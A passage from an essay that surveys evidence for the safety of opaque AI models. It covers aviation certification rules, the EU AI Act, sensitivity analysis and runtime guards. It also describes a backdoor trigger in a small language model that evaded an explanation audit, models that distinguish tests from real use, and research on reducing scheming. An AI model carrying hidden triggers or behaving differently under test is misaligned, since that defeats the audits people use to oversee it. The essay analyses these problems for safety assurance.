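Shakhovska and colleagues repeated the attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with a trigger phrase in place of the cue. When 20% of one class of training messages contained the phrase, the attack worked 99% of the time, and the results of the usual checks again barely changed. This time the explanation audit also missed the trigger, because it examined only ordinary messages that did not contain the phrase. They report this as a limit of their framework. This is the paper's most important result for claims about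 hidden objectives, because the same kind of audit could miss an objective that stays inactive on ordinary inputs. To rule out such an objective, an explanation would have to cover the parts of a network that ordinary inputs never activate.

### Is reliability enough?

Some philosophers argue that we can be justified in trusting an algorithm without understanding it. *Grounds for trust* (2019) defends this view, called *computational reliabilism*, for computations whose steps nobody can fully survey. In a later version, *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) argues that we are justified in believing an output if it comes from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that produces true outputs most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from testing and good engineering, a good fit with established science, and debate and replication by other researchers. Durán compares this to a microscope,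 which people trust because of the laws of optics, the training of its users and the scientific community that checks what they observe.

A high test score is not enough to meet this standard. Durán rejects the conclusions of a 2016 network that sorted ID photos into criminals and non-criminals, with a reported accuracy of about 95%, because there is no scientific support for identifying a criminal by facial features alone. He also warns that an algorithm may be reliable in only some places. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

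The most familiar argument for this position comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they use general anaesthetics every day without a full account of how these cause unconsciousness. A plausible explanation can even mislead doctors until a trial measures the outcomes. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because these are linked to sudden death. A large trial then found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

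But aspirin also shows that decades of apparently safe use can hide a danger to a small group. It had been in use for some 80 years before doctors linked it, around 1980, to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections.

Medicines also differ from AI models in important ways. Seth and Sankarapu point out that, in aviation and medical devices, engineers know more about how things fail, and physics and chemistry limit what can happen. Some models can tell tests from real use, whereas a drug cannot recognise that it is in a clinical trial. Attackers search for inputs that make a model fail, but usually nobody is looking for patients in whom a drug will fail. And one fault in a widely used model can affect millions of people on the same day, before anyone notices a pattern.

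The analogy works best for components where these differences hardly apply. For example, the network that detects no-entry signs for taxiing aircraft has a narrow task, human backup and a tolerance that testing can feasibly check. Trials and monitoring could support a claim about it much as they do for a medicine. They give far less support to a claim that a general-purpose language model has no hidden objective. Durán says that computational reliabilism offers no absolute assurances, and he leaves open how to weigh different kinds of evidence when they conflict. "Most of the time" is also far from a tolerance that a safety argument could use.

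### Sobol indices inside a transformer

Sensitivity analysis can also contribute to an explanation if researchers apply it to a model's internal components. *Beyond Importance* does this with Jansen's formula. The output Y is the gap between a language model's score for the right answer and its score for a wrong one. While the model processes a prompt, the researchers replace one component's output with the output that the same component produced for a similar prompt. The component's *swap index* is

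E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2 Var Y),

where Y_swap is the value of Y after the replacement. A second index uses zeros in place of the other prompt's values, which amounts to deleting the component. If swapping does more damage than deleting, the component probably carries information that is specific to the prompt. If deleting does more damage, the network probably needs the component for something more general.

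The researchers tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, which they divided into 24 components. Given the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the model correctly answered "Yahoo". When they replaced the output of one component in the first layer with its output for a prompt about the location of Cologne Carnival, "Yahoo" fell from first place to 95th. Across 500 pairs of prompts, standard methods ranked this component between 9th and 13th in importance for recalling facts, while the swap index ranked it first.

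They then tested what information the component carries. Its swap index was 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both their subject and the kind of fact they asked for. The index was still fairly high, at 0.172, when the prompts shared a subject, but fell to 0.081 when the prompts asked for the same kind of fact. The component therefore seems to carry mainly information about the kind of fact requested. An attention component near the end of the network showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that it retrieves information about the subject.

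As a check, the researchers deleted all but two of the 24 components. The model still answered 70.0% of the factual prompts correctly when they kept the top two ranked by the swap index, compared with 57.4% when they kept the top two from a ranking based on deletion. This is good evidence that the swap index identified components that matter for the task.

The results are still only a small part of an explanation. They concern single-word answers from two small models, and a component's role can change from one task to another. Components' outputs also depend on one another, so the estimates are not true Sobol indices. A true index cannot exceed 1, so the researchers treat a higher estimate as a sign that a replacement may have pushed the model into an unrealistic state, and they do not interpret it.

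Like other averages over ordinary inputs, the method can miss hidden triggers. If a component affects the answer only when a secret phrase is present, and none of the prompts contains that phrase, swapping or deleting the component does not change the answer and both indices are zero. An auditor who already suspected a phrase could swap in activations from a prompt that contains it and see which components change the answer, but would still need some other way to find the phrase.

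## What do certification bodies and AI developers accept as evidence?

Regulators have to make decisions about opaque models before anyone has settled how much understanding a safety argument needs. Aviation has the most detailed guidance, which does not require a mechanistic explanation of learned models but excludes them from the functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

### Why aviation's software rules do not fit learned weights

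Aircraft software normally has to meet DO-178C, an industry standard accepted by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Developers must link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and must be able to trace each piece of code back to a requirement. For example, if a warning has to sound below 500 feet, a reviewer can find the line that compares the altitude with 500. The reviewer can also question any line that serves no requirement.

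In a trained network, no single line of code or weight implements a requirement, because the network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of weights acting together. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that coverage, the usual measure of how thorough tests are, also fails for neural networks. For ordinary software, developers record which parts of the code their tests have run, because a part that never runs may need another test or may do something nobody intended. A neural network uses all its units to some degree on every input, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

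The difficulty with the networks that aviation regulators are considering is that nobody can trace their outputs to a requirement. People sometimes blame randomness instead. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, refers in *WG-114* to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues disagree, and they are right about these networks, which finish training before they enter service and so produce the same output for the same input.

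Regulators ask developers to keep records of which raw data, preparation steps and training runs produced each version of a model. After an incident, investigators could use these records to find a batch of mislabelled images, but not to identify which computations inside the network caused the error.

### What EASA and the standards group ask for

EASA's AI rules are still unfinished. EASA published its main guidance in March 2024 and, according to its rulemaking plan, is basing binding rules on it. It proposed the first detailed specifications in November 2025. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft expansion of the guidance, adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a human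 present (EASA, 2026).

EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, are writing a joint standard for machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) still described the standard as a draft in October, and EUROCAE now lists a target of 31 December 2026.

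Bezzecchi and colleagues, and EASA (2026) in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, describe the main kinds of evidence that EASA expects:

| Subject | What the applicant has to provide |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | The conditions and input ranges in which the model will work, and the uses it is unsuitable for |
| Data | Evidence that the data are accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the operating domain |
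| Generalisation | A numerical limit on how much worse the model does on new data |
| Robustness | Evidence of stable behaviour under noise, small disturbances and unusual conditions |
| Explainability | Information about how the model produces its results, in enough detail for the people who need it |

The operating domain is central to this evidence, yet *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that developers get no further guidance on how to define it. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of definition for the same collision-avoidance system. One lists the ranges of the network's inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, while the other includes the weather and the pilot's reaction time. They treat the two as equivalent for their purposes, but a worst-case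 bound over the network's inputs would not cover a pilot who reacts too slowly.

The requirement on generalisation is harder to meet than it sounds. A classical result limits a network's error rate on new inputs using only its training data. If B bits are enough to store all the weights and there are n independent training examples, then with confidence 1−α,

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((B ln 2 + ln(1/α)) / (2n)).

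The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each of the 2^B settings of the weights and adds up the chances that each looks better than it is. A network with a million 32-bit weights has B = 32 million, so reducing the last term to 1 percentage point takes about 110 billion examples. With separate test data, the weights are fixed before the test, so B drops out, and about 23,000 examples are enough at 99% confidence. Sharper bounds exist, but a test on fresh data is usually much easier to defend. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine such testing with theoretical analysis.

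EASA's explainability requirement is that engineers and certifiers have enough information to find faults and justify the model's behaviour, and that pilots have enough to use its advice. This does not require a mechanistic explanation, and acceptable techniques may include heat maps. Where nobody can fully understand a model's internal logic, Bezzecchi and colleagues say, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

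Aviation does not yet allow learned components in the most critical functions. It assigns software a level from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B, and the first edition of the joint standard also covers nothing above level C. Both cover only models that finish learning, from labelled examples, before they enter service.

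This restriction fits what testing can show. On large airliners, the usual limit for failures associated with level C is 1 per 100,000 flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 flight hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft could fly in a year. Demonstrating the limit for catastrophic failures, 1 per billion flight hours, would take about 3 billion. The levels set how rigorous development must be, so meeting level C does not prove that a network achieves a particular failure rate.

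The FAA has reservations about the joint standard because it emphasises the development process over the finished model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the model and provide evidence for each:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones;
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operating domain;
- the expected error;
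- the statistical confidence in the output;
- sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when an input is disturbed;
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

Sensitivity analysis could help with the fifth item. But the definition does not specify whether it means the average or the largest possible change, and an average would hide the jump in the 36-input model.

The FAA has already agreed on a way to approve one network. Collins Aerospace proposed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at level D. Collins supplied a description of the network and its operating domain, details of the data and training, and test results. This shows that regulators can approve an opaque component under existing rules, although a wrong answer in this case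 would do little harm.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act applies across industries and is much less specific. Three of its articles matter most here.

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights (quoted in Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*), reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance.

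Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and protect the system against threats such as tampered training data. The article mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

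None of these articles sets a tolerance, a confidence level or a number of tests, or requires a particular method such as formal proof. The thresholds under Article 9 only have to suit the system's purpose, so the provider proposes its own ε, whereas in Levy and Perl's statistical certificate the regulator sets it publicly. The Act's figure of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is the amount of training computation above which a model is presumed to have systemic risk, and does not measure safety.

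This flexibility is useful because no single failure rate would suit both a medical device and a system that screens job applications. But two companies could follow the same articles and produce evidence of very different strength. Technical standards will have to provide most of the detail. In aviation, the EASA specifications proposed in November 2025 are meant to supply it for the part of the Act that contains Articles 9 and 15.

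The duties for high-risk systems have also been postponed. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the AI Act and the EU's main aviation regulation. Under the adopted amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 55, which is not part of the high-risk rules, has applied since August 2025.

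### What frontier developers' safety cases rest on

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have borrowed the safety case from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reviews this work. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which require stronger safeguards as models reach defined levels of dangerous capability. Much of the published evidence is in system cards, which describe a model's risks, test results and safeguards at release.

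An *inability argument* claims that a model is not capable of causing a particular catastrophe. The UK's AI Security Institute has drafted a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks, which uses tests of the model's hacking skills as evidence. This kind of argument doesn't depend on knowing the model's goals. But it stops working once a model becomes capable enough, and it can be wrong before then if testers fail to bring out the model's full abilities.

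A *control argument* claims that monitoring and restrictions around the model would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one. Other arguments rely on the model's behaviour. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety evaluation group, which used additional training to reduce the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. The result is encouraging, but the rate was measured only in test situations, and even 1% would be a very high failure rate for a system with millions of users.

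Feakins and colleagues think work on frontier AI safety cases uses the term without following enough of the established practice. Their main complaint is that these safety cases mostly assess whether a finished model is safe to release. The argument is often that testers found nothing seriously wrong. In aerospace, a safety case also covers the design decisions that made the system safe, and engineers keep it up to date until the system is retired. Tests, such as striking propellers with birds, are only one part of it.

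Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments. One published example gives evidence that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby warn about the same weak link between a claim about what was measured and a useful claim. Another framework covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal would then count as a hazard only once the expected damage reached that level.

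Their alternative starts from a list of hazards. Developers would try to eliminate each hazard, reduce the risk from those they could not eliminate, and record who accepted the remaining risk and why. For biological weapons, for example, they could first limit dangerous material in the training data, then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then add safeguards for requests that still get through. Developers would document these steps as they took them, so an assessor could see more than a final test score.

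*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, by Habli and colleagues at the University of York, provides a broader structure. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument covers safety alongside other ethical issues, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated one connects the technical evidence with the social and ethical reasons for accepting a system. A grounded one follows established practice, which includes taking account of the setting and providing more rigorous evidence for greater risks. For example, the wildfire satellite argument starts with the whole alert service rather than the network.

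Habli co-wrote both the criticism and the proposed alternative. Developers could reasonably reply that a better structure does not supply missing evidence, and Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on frontier models. If nobody can show that a model has no hidden objective, recording the problem in a hazard log will not solve it, but would make it harder to overlook. Starting with the whole system also directs attention to protections outside the model.

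### Limiting the system instead of the model

Bloomfield and Rushby would treat a network as an untrusted black box and have the rest of the system compensate for it, as *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* notes. One option is a *guard*, a simple, thoroughly verified program that checks each output and blocks unsafe ones. Another is an independent backup that does the same job in a different way. *Runtime monitors* such as SafeML, which checked for unfamiliar images in the simulated convoy, can trigger the switch to the backup.

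If the model fails with probability p and the guard misses a share m of those failures, the system fails with probability

p × m.

If a model fails once in 10,000 uses and a guard misses 1 in 1,000 of those failures, the system fails once in 10 million uses. Engineers have to measure the guard's miss rate on cases where the model has failed, because conditions that cause the model to fail, such as fog, may also cause the guard to miss the failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 real failures, and the guard must catch all of them. At one failure in 10,000 uses, collecting that many would take about 30 million uses. Engineers can create artificial failures instead, but these may be easier to catch than real ones.

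A proof can avoid this statistical problem. The delivery robot's speed cap has m = 0 for the hazard of a speed command above 10 km/h, however the network behaves. Christensen and colleagues do something similar for aircraft collision avoidance. Engineers have calculated the right advice for each encounter in a large set and stored it in a table. Even a heavily reduced version of one such table takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can approximate the table in much less space, but its advice sometimes differs from the table's.

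Christensen and colleagues run their networks on every encounter in the tables for two simplified systems, about 39 million in total. Whenever a network's advice is wrong, they store the right advice in a small correction table, which the system checks before using the network. The networks they recommend are right on at least 97% of the entries. Including the corrections, the system for horizontal manoeuvres is almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table, and the one for vertical manoeuvres is more than 10 times smaller. Both match the original tables at every listed encounter, although nobody has explained the networks.

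The guarantee does not cover the gaps between those encounters. The horizontal table has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, 9 degrees apart on average, and real aircraft will usually be between them. An earlier version of the method used a solver to check whole regions, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time until the aircraft would be closest. Matching the table also does not prove that the table's advice is safe. Above all, the method requires a complete list of right answers, which nobody has for street photos or conversations.

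### A landing system that checks its own measurements

When no such list exists, engineers can sometimes check a network's output against known facts. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, do this for a network that helps an aircraft work out its position from a camera image of the runway. The network finds the runway's four corners in the image and estimates the uncertainty in each coordinate. The check adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals:

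1. Calculate the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
2. Use the runway's known dimensions to calculate where its corners should appear from that position.
3. Divide each gap between the network's corners and the calculated ones by its predicted standard deviation, square the results and add them up, with a correction for the fitting in step 1.
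4. Reject the measurement if the total is too large.

Suppose the network puts the far end of the runway much too close. No position of the aircraft would make a runway of the known length look like that, so the gaps are large and the system raises an alarm. The check doesn't require knowing how the network made the mistake.

Valentin and colleagues trained several versions of their model on 10,093 images and evaluated them on 1,261 others. The version they used for the safety check located corners with an average error of 0.80 pixels, compared with 1.46 for a more conventional design. All the versions processed 30 to 60 images a second on an ordinary laptop. To test the check, they simulated a 184-metre error in the position of the runway's far end. The resulting totals were clearly separate from those for normal predictions.

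The threshold controls the false alarm rate. Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so two independent comparisons remain. If the errors follow the predicted bell curves, the total exceeds a threshold t with probability e^(−t/2). A threshold of 9.2 therefore rejects 1% of good measurements. At 30 images a second, that is 54 false alarms in a three-minute approach. Raising the threshold to 27.6 reduces the rate to one in a million good measurements, or one false alarm in about 185 approaches.

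These figures are very sensitive to the predicted uncertainties. Valentin and colleagues found the network slightly overconfident and suggest increasing its predicted standard deviations by about 20%. Without that correction, the one-in-a-million threshold would produce a false alarm about once every three approaches. False alarms are a nuisance, but standard deviations that are too large are more dangerous because they make real errors harder to detect.

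The formula gives no limit on missed errors. Even if the check caught the simulated error in all 1,261 images, this would show with 95% confidence only that it misses at most about 0.24% of errors of that kind. It can miss other kinds entirely. For example, if all four corners shift sideways by 10 pixels, the picture looks almost as it would if the aircraft had turned slightly, so the coordinates appear consistent even though the calculated orientation is wrong. Many other combinations of errors can go undetected in this way because there are only two independent comparisons for eight coordinates. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly correlated errors are impossible to detect. They also used images already cropped to contain the runway, and say that the system needs further validation on real-world images.

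### When guards and monitors are enough

A guard or monitor can support a strong safety argument if it detects the danger in time and the system has a safe fallback. A landing aircraft that loses its vision system can usually climb away and try again, or the pilot can land using other instruments. Engineers then have to show that the detection and the fallback work, and they may understand both even if they do not understand the network.

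Some systems can detect danger but have no safe fallback. A monitor might detect that a network controlling an aircraft is making it dive, but switching off the network helps only if something else can fly the aircraft. Emergency braking has a similar problem, because stopping for every doubtful image could cause rear-end collisions. EASA's June 2026 draft guidance covers operations where the human user is remote or absent. Such operations would remove the most common fallback in today's applications, a pilot who can take over.

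A chatbot can nearly always decline to answer, and declining is often fairly safe, but no simple program can recognise every harmful answer. Another language model can check the chatbot's answers, but it is also opaque and may make the same mistakes, especially if an attacker can find wording that causes both to fail. Limits on payments or file access are easier to verify, but they cannot detect whether a permitted payment is part of a fraud, or whether a piece of advice will lead someone to do harm a month later.
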